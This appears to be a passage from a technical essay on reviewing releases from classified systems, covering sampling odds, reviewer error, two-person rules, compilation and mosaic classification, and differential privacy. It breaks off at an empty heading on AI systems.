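A reviewer who checks a 1 percent sample has a 1 percent chance of finding a lone bad record. If there are 100 bad records, the chance of finding at least one is about 63 percent, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

| Bad records | Chance that a 1% sample finds any | Chance that a 20% sample finds any | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 26% |
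| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 3% |

The 63 percent is the chance that the sample contains at least one bad record, not the share of bad records it catches. On average the sample contains only one of the 100, and the other 99 will leave unless finding one stops the whole batch. Reviewers therefore have to sample before release and read every record if they find a problem. Sampling after release can still show that the process is faulty, but it cannot bring the records back.

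Sampling works well against repeated mistakes, such as a program that mislabels every hundredth file, but it is nearly useless against a spy who needs to smuggle out only one document. The sample also has to be random. If reviewers applying the 20 percent minimum in *trusted download* always read the first fifth of a printout, anyone who knew this could put the secret on the last page.

The formula assumes a reviewer recognizes every bad record in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only 70 percent of them, the effective fraction falls from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, and the chance of finding at least one of the 100 falls from 63 percent to about 50 percent.

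Sampling is probably most useful as a check on the filter. Reviewers can read the quarantined messages and a small random sample of the ones the filter passed. In the example above, one improper message remains among 9,491, so a 1 percent sample has only a 1 percent chance of including it. But if the filter starts missing hundreds of improper messages after a change in vocabulary, reviewers should find some of them in the sample fairly soon.

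### How often reviewers are wrong

There is little public evidence on how accurate release reviewers are. The closest evidence comes from declassification, where people also apply written guidance to documents. It shows that reviewers sometimes release information they should withhold and sometimes withhold information they should release.

Between 1999 and 2006, American agencies re-reviewed records that the National Archives had already opened to the public and withdrew at least 25,315 of them. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. It found that 64 percent clearly met the standard for continued classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. The original reviewers had released many records that still met the standard, and the later reviewers had withdrawn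 many that did not.

The auditors found that staff had sometimes misread the declassification guidance or failed to recognize information that another agency needed to review. In one collection of 55 boxes, miscommunication between a reviewer and the archives also led staff to release some records that the agencies meant to withhold and to withhold some that they meant to release. A digital signature on each approved item would probably have prevented that mistake.

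The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) stretched the audit's result by treating it as a snapshot of classification across the government. The sample contained only records that an agency had already chosen to withdraw, and the share that clearly deserved withdrawal ranged from 50 to 98 percent depending on which re-review they came from. The CIA made some of the bad withdrawals deliberately, pulling unclassified records to disguise which ones it wanted to protect. The audit also can't show what share of secrets a reviewer misses in ordinary traffic. The records were decades old, and nobody was trying to smuggle anything past the reviewers.

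In laboratory experiments, people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, because they get used to answering "no". In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

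Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that most of these extra misses disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer. In their simpler task, volunteers apparently made many of the errors by answering too fast, then noticed them a moment later. A guard could easily use this by holding each approved item for a few minutes so the reviewer can withdraw the approval.

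Release reviewers also search for something rare, but they read for meaning, and a secret has no fixed appearance, unlike a hammer or a wrench. Rarity probably has the same effect on them, though the percentages may differ. The forecaster's bland sentence seems harder to spot than a tool.

Automated advice can also make reviewers less careful. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for those without it. A reviewer whose filter has reported no problems is in a similar position.

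Experts are also vulnerable. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for the least experienced. Radiologists are a better comparison than students because they are specialists making a judgment they make at work, although they were rating images, not reading text.

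The obvious remedy is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the filter's. The State Department's cable reviewers agreed with 99.5 percent of the model's decisions to declassify, but some of that agreement may have been deference to the model if they could see its decisions while they checked them.

### Whether people are worth the trouble

The best reason to have a person review releases is that they know the context. A reviewer at the air base may know that the northern airstrip is officially unused, that an exercise begins on Thursday and that the relief organization shares an office with journalists. Much of this will never appear in a word list or a classification guide. Someone could give a language model these facts, but people often don't know which ones matter until they see the document.

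People can also respond to cases that the policy's writers did not foresee. A filter generally either blocks a report or passes it, while a good reviewer can ask the forecaster why the report needs hourly readings and suggest daily ones.

Accountability encourages reviewers to withhold too much as well as to read carefully, which weakens it as an argument for human review. A named reviewer may have to explain a release, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants human users to answer for every transfer they perform. If a reviewer releases a secret, the log will have the reviewer's name on it, while a needless refusal usually has no consequences for the reviewer.

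Pressure from colleagues works in the other direction. The person who wants the file released may work beside the reviewer, and on the DCSA form, the manager who nominates a transfer agent also supervises that agent's work. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator on checking AI decisions, lists independence, authority, knowledge and experience among the things a reviewer needs. These are hard to combine in release review because the people who know the subject best usually work on the project requesting the release. An owner can at least have someone outside the project assess the reviewers, and count a well-founded refusal as good work even when it delays the project.

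Fatigue is easier to deal with because an owner can measure it. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that their screeners see, and a guard's owner could similarly insert invented secrets into the material that reviewers read. The planted items would show how many violations each reviewer misses and how quickly performance declines during a shift. Reviewers would also see violations more often. The guard would have to stop every planted item automatically, and the invented secrets must not resemble real ones too closely. Shorter shifts would help too, but each reviewer would then read fewer than 90,000 words a day, and full review is already expensive at that rate.

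None of this helps with data that people can't interpret. A reviewer can look at every number in a table of 50,000 sensor readings and still not know whether the last digits carry a message. Converting data to text doesn't make it meaningful to the reviewer, so approving such a file amounts to trusting the program that wrote it. The owner is better off setting a rule that limits what the file can contain, as with the truck reports, and having the reviewer examine that rule instead of the numbers. If any such limit would make the data useless, the reviewer should follow the old rule for unintelligible data and treat the file as classified.

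## Two-person rules for sensitive releases

Agencies often require a second person because a lone reviewer can miss a secret or, if dishonest, approve a theft. This requirement can mean at least four things, each of which protects against a different failure.

### One request under four rules

Suppose the forecaster's weather report has to leave on a disc. The forecaster requests the release, a reviewer approves it, and a technician makes the copy.

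Separation of duties means that different people do different steps of a task. The forecaster may request a release but not approve it, and the reviewer may approve it but not write the disc. Each step still depends on one person, so nobody checks the reviewer's judgment.

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an action before it takes effect. A reviewer who wants to leak a document therefore cannot release it on their own approval alone.

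Two-person integrity means no one may be alone with protected material, so that each person can notice misuse by the other. Here the rule applies to the technician, who could otherwise copy a secret flight schedule onto the disc along with the approved report.

For a second opinion, another qualified person reads the report independently. Of the four rules, this is the only one meant mainly to catch honest mistakes, such as overlooking the sentence about Thursday's departures.

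| Rule | Forecaster approves own request | Dishonest reviewer approves a secret | Technician adds a file | Honest reviewer misses a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dual authorization | Needs one more approval | Needs one more approval | No effect | Helps only if both read the file |
| Two-person integrity | No effect | No effect | Makes it hard | No effect |
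| Second opinion | No effect | Helps only if binding | No effect | May catch it |

Official definitions don't clearly separate these rules. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* describes a storage and handling system that requires the "presence and actions" of two people, which is closer to two-person integrity. NIST defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance of material by at least two people. But NIST's catalogue of safeguards, as reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), treats "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization and requires only two approvals. An agency that orders "two-person control" without defining it could therefore get either two people physically present or just two electronic approvals.

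Both glossary entries require each person to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. A security guard who can't understand the technician's commands would not meet that standard.

### Launch keys, discs and administrators

Most people know the two-person rule from nuclear weapons. In American missile launch centers, the switches were too far apart for one officer to turn both. Staff who handle the most sensitive cryptographic keys follow a similar rule. Their safe has two combination locks, and nobody knows both combinations. Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* cites the case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union, as a precedent for later rules on computer administrators.

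Those later rules followed two large leaks. In 2010 WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network, which had 400,000 to 500,000 users in that department alone. Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate in their *Joint Statement for the Record* that units in the field had relied too heavily on removable media. The department disabled writing to such media on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet machines. It placed the rest under strict controls, such as designated kiosks with two-person rules, and its security software reported every write as it happened.

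President Obama then signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). The White House fact sheet *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* explains that the order required agencies with classified networks to name a senior official for safeguarding classified information, set up a program to detect insider threats, and assess their own compliance. By then, agencies had also cut the number of users who could write to removable media.

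None of this stopped Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii. He took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from NSA systems between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access. Alexander announced that anyone copying data from a secure NSA network to a portable device would need a second person present, according to Sampson in the Daily Dot. The agency also began to require a second administrator whenever one accessed or moved key information, and it locked its server rooms so that only two-person teams could enter. Alexander said there were about 15,000 sites to fix.

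Three years later, in 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the NSA's 40 post-Snowden measures and found two-person access to data centers only partly in place. At three of the four sites they visited, auditors saw unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment. An unlocked rack weakens the two-person rule because one person can reach a machine while the other is busy elsewhere in the room.

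The NSA had also promised to reduce its number of data transfer agents, the people who may move data on removable media. It did not know how many it had, because its manually kept list had become corrupted. In early 2014 it made all agents reapply, compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and counted the difference as a reduction. The number of agents rose over the following year.

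The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) still listed two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms among the controls that sites had not properly implemented. After nine years, the NSA had not fully implemented the rule, although it had more reason to do so than almost any other organization. Neither inspector general reported a theft that resulted from these gaps.

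Cost is probably part of the explanation. Schneier on Security's *Protecting Against Leakers* says that two-person control can double personnel costs, and argues that the best defense is to need fewer trusted people. The Defense Department did this in 2011 by disabling disc writing on most machines before assigning two people to the others.

### What a second reviewer catches

Two-person integrity is mostly a safeguard against theft. How much a second reviewer helps catch honest mistakes depends on whether both reviewers tend to miss the same things.

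Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of improper items, and the guard releases an item only if both approve. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If each misses a share p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent. This is three times the 4 percent of secrets that would get out if the reviewers' errors were independent, although each reviewer still misses 20 percent.

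| Correlation | Missed by the first reviewer, of 1,000 improper items | Of those, caught by the second | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose a third of improper items hide the secret in bland wording, as the forecaster's sentence does, and each reviewer misses 60 percent of those and nothing else. Each then misses 20 percent overall, and together they miss 12 percent (a third of 0.6 × 0.6), so the correlation is exactly 0.5. Adding reviewers reduces misses slowly. Three would miss 7.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if their errors were independent, and four would miss slightly more than two reviewers with independent errors.

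Shared training makes the overlap worse. If the classification guide omits the northern airstrip, two people trained on that guide will both pass a report that mentions it. Shared tools have the same effect, as when six people looked at the Northern Ireland police spreadsheet in a program that did not display its hidden tab.

The second reviewer may also see the first one's verdict. A colleague's approval strongly suggests that there is nothing to find, and a junior reviewer may hesitate to contradict a senior one. The first reviewer can become careless too, knowing that someone else will read the file. If this raised each person's miss rate from 20 to 35 percent and the correlation stayed at 0.5, both would miss about 24 percent, compared with 20 percent for one careful reviewer working alone.

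Hospitals have published more thorough tests of two-person checks than intelligence agencies have. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Researchers who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observations with medical records to find errors.

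Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 1 percent of these got an independent one. In 92.5 percent of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. Required double-checks had no significant association with fewer errors, but this finding is limited because only 231 of the doses that required one had a missing or incomplete check to compare with. Optional double-checks were associated with 29 percent lower odds of an error, although nurses may check more carefully when they choose to check. The 1 percent figure is still strong evidence that staff under a double-check rule will tend to do a quick check that isn't independent unless something prevents it.

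A release system can keep the first verdict from influencing the second reviewer more easily than a hospital ward can, because it can hide that verdict until the second reviewer has recorded a decision. The owner can also choose two people who are likely to notice different things, such as a meteorologist and someone who knows file formats, and have them open the file in different programs. The owner can then plant invented secrets to measure how often both reviewers miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses about 20 of 100 secrets and both miss the same 12, the correlation between their misses is around 0.5, and the second reviewer catches about half as many of the first's misses as an independent reviewer would.

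Even a well-run second review delays harmless files. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of them and the errors are independent, nearly 10 percent will get at least one refusal. Reading also takes twice as long, so the earlier batch of 10,000 messages would need about 67 working days instead of 33. This is a good reason to save the second review for the riskiest releases. CSIAC reports that staff can set up the ISSE guard for one reviewer or two.

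### Experiments on four eyes

Anti-corruption bodies recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must conduct a piece of business, because a briber would then have to corrupt both.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. One player could send up to 12 units of money to another player acting as an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units to give the sender 16, at a cost of 24 to the public. Other participants bore that cost in most sessions, and in two sessions it came out of a donation to Doctors without Borders. The instructions did not mention bribery, and the same players stayed together for ten rounds.

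Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Members of a pair first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest option won by default, so either official could block a deal. If each official had a 25 percent chance of going along with a deal, two who decided independently would both do so about 6 percent of the time.

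Single officials completed 25 percent of the possible deals. Pairs completed 47 percent when each member faced the same incentives as a single official, and 42 percent when they had to split the bribe. The messages suggest that talk of profit displaced concern for the public. Keeping one's side of a corrupt bargain was profitable over ten rounds, and pairs were apparently better at recognizing this.

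Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, found something similar using games with equivalent outcomes. People were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs two people to agree, than in embezzlement, which one person can do alone. Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility. But a later experiment that put the pair on the briber's side found no effect in a single round and smaller bribes when the game was repeated.

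These results don't transfer directly to a release guard. Schikora's officials could veto a deal but couldn't report it, whereas a spy who asks a colleague to approve a stolen document risks arrest if the colleague refuses. The experiments are more relevant to two engineers on a late project who both want a file released and can talk each other into it. It is a good idea to have them vote separately, without a chat. If two reviewers disagree, the file should go to a third person from another office so that the pair can't negotiate.

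### Enforcing two approvals

If the rule exists only on paper, one person can break it by signing twice or borrowing a colleague's card. A guard can enforce it as follows:

1. The forecaster submits the report. The guard locks the file and computes its hash.
2. The guard picks two reviewers at random, leaving out the forecaster.
3. Each reviewer reads the file on a separate computer and signs a record of the hash, the destination and an expiry time. Neither can see the other's decision.
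4. The guard checks that both signatures are valid, that they belong to different people, and that they cover the exact file about to leave.
5. It releases the file and logs both names.

Both signatures cover the file's hash, so even correcting a typo after the first approval means both reviewers have to start again. If the reviewers use separate computers, an attacker who wants to swap the file before they sign it has to infect both.

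The owner can also split the key that signs releases, so that any two of three holders can use it but none can use it alone. The best-known method, from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the key on a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and gives the three holders the values of 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find 7 where x = 0. A holder who has only the 10 can draw a line from it to any key at all. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, so that a single point gives no clue.)

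A rule that requires any two of three holders is a compromise between security and convenience. If each holder is available 90 percent of the time, a rule that needs both of two holders works 81 percent of the time, while two-of-three works 97 percent of the time. But two-of-three also lets any of three pairs approve a release instead of just one, which roughly triples the small chance that some pair is corrupt.

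When two holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep a copy of the key. Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder uses a share to produce part of a signature, and software joins the parts without assembling the key. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues emphasize dual authorization for operations on protected AI models, and they accept either split keys or a workflow that collects several approvals. For a release guard, two ordinary signatures are probably better because the log then shows who approved what, while a threshold signature may look the same whichever two holders made it.

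An administrator who can add names to the list of authorized reviewers can invent a second reviewer and supply both approvals, so changes to the list also need two approvals. The case of Edward Snowden, a former NSA systems administrator, shows why the two-person rule must cover administrators too.

The cryptography proves that two keys were used to approve one exact file, but not that two people read it carefully, or at all. A guard could record how long each reviewer had the file open, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Planted items that should be rejected are a better test, since a reviewer who approves without reading will approve those too.

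### Collusion, coercion and emergencies

The NIST catalogue suggests rotating dual-authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion. If 2 of 20 reviewers work for an adversary and can choose to work together, the rule offers no protection. A guard that picks pairs at random will pair those two in one of every 190 draws on average.

They could keep trying, however, and over 100 submissions the chance of drawing the corrupt pair at least once is about 41 percent. The guard should draw the pair only after it has locked the file, so that an accomplice can't wait for the right reviewers before submitting a secret. The guard should also report repeated refusals to someone outside the office, because at least one honest reviewer sees the stolen document in each failed attempt.

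Rotating reviewers may also help by breaking up long relationships. Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, used a similar bribery game and matched bribers with different officials in every round. Bribes fell by almost half compared with fixed pairs. But a reviewer from another office may not know that the northern airstrip is officially unused. A practical compromise is to keep one reviewer who knows the subject and rotate the other.

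Coercion is harder to deal with because the person under threat may follow every step correctly. Placing reviewers in different buildings forces an attacker to threaten two people in two places. A duress code can also help: a reviewer under threat enters a different PIN, and the screen shows a normal approval while the guard quietly quarantines the file and raises an alarm. Pressure from a manager is far more common than a threat of violence, and a duress code doesn't help against it. If both reviewers report to the person who wants the file released, that person effectively controls both approvals, so at least one reviewer should have a different manager.

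Waiting for a second approval can do harm in an emergency, and the NIST catalogue tells organizations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Suppose a storm is closing in on an airstrip where the relief organization's plane is about to land, and the second reviewer is not answering the phone. Many systems let one person override the rule and explain later. That works for honest users, but a thief can also declare an emergency, and the secret will have left before any explanation is due.

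Agreeing on the emergency messages in advance would be safer. Two people could approve a list of 16 fixed warnings, such as "airstrip closed" or "severe wind, do not land", and the guard could let any single duty officer send one. A dishonest officer could use the choice of warning as a code, but each message would carry at most 4 bits. Any other message would still need two approvals, so the owner would need enough reviewers on call at night.

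## Harmless releases that reveal a secret together

Two honest reviewers can judge a file correctly and still help give away a secret, because they sign off on that file alone. Suppose four items leave the air base in one week. A supplier gets an order for fuel at the north gate on Wednesday, and a caterer gets an order for 60 packed breakfasts at 4 a.m. on Thursday. The local council is told that the road past the northern airstrip will close that morning, and the relief organization receives a forecast of clear skies. None of the items mentions a flight, but someone who has all four can make a good guess about Thursday's secret departures.

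### Compilations, mosaics and inferences

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 (2009) covers part of this problem. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the usual standards for classification and must not be revealed by any single item. At the air base, the new relationship is the link between the fuel, the breakfasts and the road, so an official could classify a document that listed all three.

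The test is whether the collection reveals something new. Classification specialists have disagreed about collections that reveal nothing new but would take an adversary months to assemble. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells officials not to classify a compilation merely because it gathers a lot of information in one place, unless they can explain the damage to national security. Under the manual, several Confidential items may also become Secret when combined.

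The mosaic effect is a looser idea, the knowledge gained by combining releases that are each harmless alone. The pieces may come from several agencies, a newspaper and a satellite photograph, and may appear over many years. It's possible that nobody in government ever holds them all in one document, so there may be no compilation to classify.

Inference means working out an unstated fact from a stated one, and a single release can be enough. The hourly weather readings from the officially unused airstrip implied that somebody was using it. A reviewer who knows the base can catch that by reading one document carefully. Reading the breakfast order carefully, however, would not have revealed the other three items.

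A reviewer often can't settle a compilation question alone. The order's implementing rules, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), let staff apply existing guidance if it covers the combination. If the combination reveals something new that may need protection, staff must refer it to an official with the authority to classify information in the first place.

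The marking rules also make classified compilations harder for guards to handle. Every paragraph in one may be marked (U), for unclassified, while the document as a whole is Secret. The document must then explain when its parts form a classified compilation and when they don't. Software that gives a document the highest label of any of its parts would label such a document unclassified.

These rules are still in force. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) describes the 2009 order as the source of the classification rules. ISOO's list of notices, which has entries up to November 2026, still includes a 2017 notice on compilation. According to ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, that notice sets out when a compilation needs a new classification decision and who must make it.

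### Two averages and one pilot

Statistics can reveal a secret through simple arithmetic. Suppose the base reports that its ten pilots flew an average of 41 hours last month. A separate safety report says that nine of them, everyone except the detachment commander, averaged 38 hours. Neither report gives a figure for any one person. But the ten flew 410 hours in total and the nine flew 342, so the commander flew 68:

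tenth value = 10 × (average of ten) − 9 × (average of nine) = 410 − 342 = 68

An adversary now knows that the commander flew far more than the others, which may be the first sign of a secret operation.

If the base rounded both averages to the nearest hour, the commander's figure could be anywhere from 58.5 to 77.5 hours. That would hide the exact number, but a reader could still tell that it is unusually high.

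### Combat ratings and ordinary circuits

In 1982 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the compilation argument in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*. The requester wanted the Army's ratings of its major combat units, and a lower court had ordered their disclosure. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) reports that the appeals court reversed the order, holding that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for classified information could protect a sensitive compilation even if its parts were not necessarily classified. Although each rating describes only one unit, a complete set could show an enemy where the whole force was weakest.

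The Department of Defense manual gives a smaller example, the common integrated circuits that control frequencies. Anyone can buy them, and the department can't classify an unmodified commercial part. But knowing that a particular weapon contains a particular circuit may reveal something secret about the weapon. A parts list that doesn't name the weapon and a brochure about the weapon that doesn't list its parts may each be harmless, because neither connects the circuit to the weapon.

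A mosaic can also form without anyone looking for a secret. Strava, a fitness app company, published a world map of its users' exercise routes in 2017. In January 2018 people noticed that in remote parts of Syria and Afghanistan, where few locals used the app, the routes traced the outlines of military bases.

### Why an ordinary guard misses it

An ordinary guard checks each item's format, label and words before releasing it, but doesn't consider what has already left. Some guards also reset their filters between sessions, which erases anything a filter could have remembered. The audit log records earlier releases, but the guard doesn't consult it before releasing the next file, and people normally read it after something has gone wrong. Under the old *trusted download* procedure, staff checked whether files revealed more together than separately, but only for the files they were about to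 copy onto one disc.

Reviewers cannot check every combination of releases by hand. A thousand releases contain 499,500 pairs, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each pair for six hours a day would need almost 1,400 working days to compare them all. The same releases contain about 166 million groups of three, and the air base example needs at least three items to be convincing.

The guard also has no record of what the recipient has already learned from other sources. The Department of Defense tells officials to consider how a program could be linked to information that is already public. An expert writing a classification guide for one aircraft can attempt this, but a guard would have to do it for every subject on the network.

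### Known combinations and release ledgers

The simplest remedy is to list combinations already known to be sensitive. Defense officials have to put their compilation decisions in classification guides, and they are asked in the manual to supply the compilation tables as a spreadsheet, as a first step toward guides that software can read. A guard could use such a table. For the air base, it might list fuel deliveries, early meals and road closures at the northern airstrip as Secret if any two fall on the same day or on consecutive days. After the fuel order has left, the guard would stop the breakfast order and send it to a reviewer.

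Like a dirty-word list, the table misses anything nobody thought to include, and an adversary who obtained it would learn which facts to collect. The manual covers a version of this problem by allowing officials to protect even an unclassified guide if the information in it, taken together, could point to something critical.

To apply the table, the guard needs a release ledger, a record of which facts have left and who received them. A guard with a ledger could handle each new item as follows:

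1. Extract the facts in the item, such as "60 breakfasts, Thursday, 4 a.m."
2. Find the related facts that have already left.
3. Check the old and new facts together against the list of sensitive combinations.
4. Release the item and add its facts to the ledger, or hold the item for a person to decide.

The first step is easy for a form with fixed fields and much harder for prose. A language model could help, but any fact it misses will also be missing from the ledger, which affects all later decisions.

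The owner also has to decide whose knowledge to count. A separate ledger for each recipient would let the fuel order go to the supplier and the breakfast order to the caterer, although the two might talk to each other or to the same spy. Public requests for records raise the same issue. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which points out that requesters don't have to state their purpose, so someone could make a series of requests and combine the results. Assuming that all recipients share everything is safest and makes the ledger simpler, but it blocks more harmless items.

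Some entries in the ledger can expire. The breakfast order stops mattering once Thursday's departures are public, but the fact that the northern airstrip is in use may matter for years. Until its entries expire, the ledger collects related fragments on sensitive subjects, so it needs at least as much protection as the secrets someone could assemble from it.

### Limits on questions

Owners of statistical databases often refuse to answer questions about very small groups. A minimum group size of five would not have protected the detachment commander, because the two reports covered ten pilots and nine. The owner could also require any two groups to differ by at least five people, which would stop this attack but not a slightly longer one.

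Suppose Ann is the person of interest, and B, C, D and E are four separate groups of five people. An adversary asks for the total hours of four larger groups:

| Question | Group | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, B and C | 11 |
| 2 | D and E | 10 |
| 3 | B and D | 10 |
| 4 | C and E | 10 |

Adding the first two totals and subtracting the last two cancels everyone except Ann. Any two of the groups differ by at least ten people, so the answers satisfy both rules. The owner can limit the number of questions instead, but then has to know whether the people asking them are working together.

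Refusals can leak information too. If the guard passes the canteen's order every day except Thursday, the caterer learns that something is happening on Thursday. The base would do better to use a rule that doesn't depend on the secret, such as sending only a weekly total for all meals. The caterer will object because it needs to know which day to deliver the breakfasts, but a spy could use that same timing information.

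### Noise and a privacy budget

The owner can also add noise, a random error, to each published number. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, makes the protection precise. A publishing method is differentially private if its results are almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. For every set of possible results, the method must satisfy:

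P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. Including someone's record can make a result at most 11 percent more likely with ε = 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely with ε = 1.

This limit is unusually valuable against mosaics because it holds whatever else the adversary knows, so the owner doesn't have to guess what other sources the adversary has.

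The noise has to be large enough to hide one person's greatest possible effect. If no pilot can fly more than 100 hours a month, one record can change the total by at most 100. The standard method then adds random noise with an average size of 100/ε hours. The effect on a published average depends on how many people it covers:

| Pilots in the average | Typical error with ε = 1 | Typical error with ε = 0.1 |
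|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1 hours | 1 hour |
| 100,000 | 0.001 hours | 0.01 hours |

With ε = 1, the subtraction that exposed the commander would give 68 hours plus or minus a couple of hundred, so an adversary would learn very little. Legitimate readers would also lose a lot, because an average of 41 hours with a typical error of 10 is a poor guide to how much the ten pilots flew. In an average over an air force's thousands of pilots, the error would be small enough that it would hardly matter.

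Noise wears away if the owner keeps answering. Someone who gets the same total 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and reduce a typical error of 100 hours to about 11. The basic composition rule limits the damage: k releases, each with a privacy loss of ε, have a total loss of at most kε. Each release can multiply the ratio of probabilities by at most e^ε, so k of them can multiply it by at most e^(kε). This is true even if the questions differ and the adversary chooses each one after seeing the last answer. (More advanced rules give a smaller total for long series of releases, in exchange for a tiny chance that the limit fails.)

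An owner can therefore set a budget. With a total of ε = 1, the base could publish ten figures at 0.1 each and would then have to stop. Repeating a published answer with the same noise would use none of the budget. The release ledger then only has to track one number, so a guard can enforce the limit without understanding the data. Losses add up in a similar way across repeated evaluation reports on an AI model and, in the extreme case, when someone copies a model from its collected answers, but ε usually isn't measured in either case.

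People have to choose the budget, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The US Census Bureau set a total of 19.61 for the redistricting data from its 2020 census. At that level, the formal guarantee allows a result to be more than 300 million times as likely with a person's record as without it. This is a weak guarantee, though real attackers probably learn much less than it allows.

Differential privacy is often a poor fit for military secrets, even numerical ones, because it protects one record at a time. If 12 pilots take part in a secret operation, the guarantee for the group weakens from ε to 12ε. Noise that conceals one pilot's hours may leave a squadron's deployment visible in the totals.

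Prose is an even worse fit, because a weather report has no obvious equivalent of one person's record and nobody can set an upper bound on how much a single sentence might reveal. Random errors cancel out when a table averages many records, but a random error in a forecast could send a plane to the wrong airstrip. For documents, the owner has to fall back on lists of combinations, a ledger of facts and people's judgment.

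### The dispute over mosaic claims

Agencies argue that only they know enough to judge what a release would reveal when combined with other information. An outsider who asks for the breakfast order can't tell what it would reveal to someone with the fuel order, and the agency can't explain without revealing the connection. American courts have often deferred to this argument. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a case about a former CIA officer's plans to publish, a federal appeals court reasoned that a detail that looks trivial to outsiders may matter greatly to someone who knows the context.

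The argument became more important after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002 an appeals court rejected similar reasoning when the government tried to close deportation hearings to the public. The judges worried that the argument had no obvious limit. In 2003 a different appeals court, in Washington, allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people it had detained in its investigation, partly because a full list might show terrorists how the investigation was going.

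David Pozen made the best-known criticism of the theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that the theory is basically valid, since intelligence services do assemble fragments, but he objected that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could prove wrong. An agency can assert that some adversary might combine a document with some other piece of information, without identifying the adversary or the information. No evidence could refute that, and an agency could use the same assertion to withhold any document, however harmless. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

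Pozen's criticism is much stronger against loose mosaic claims than against classification by compilation, because the executive order requires the combined information to reveal a specific new relationship. The defense manual also tells officials to state exactly which combination is classified and at what level. Secrecy can prevent an agency from publishing this explanation, but an agency that can't give it privately to a cleared judge or an outside panel probably doesn't have a mosaic.

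An outside panel already exists, but it is slow. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel decides appeals over whether information should stay classified, and its rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting. Over half had gone to the panel because an agency missed a deadline to respond.

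### AI systems that assemble the pieces

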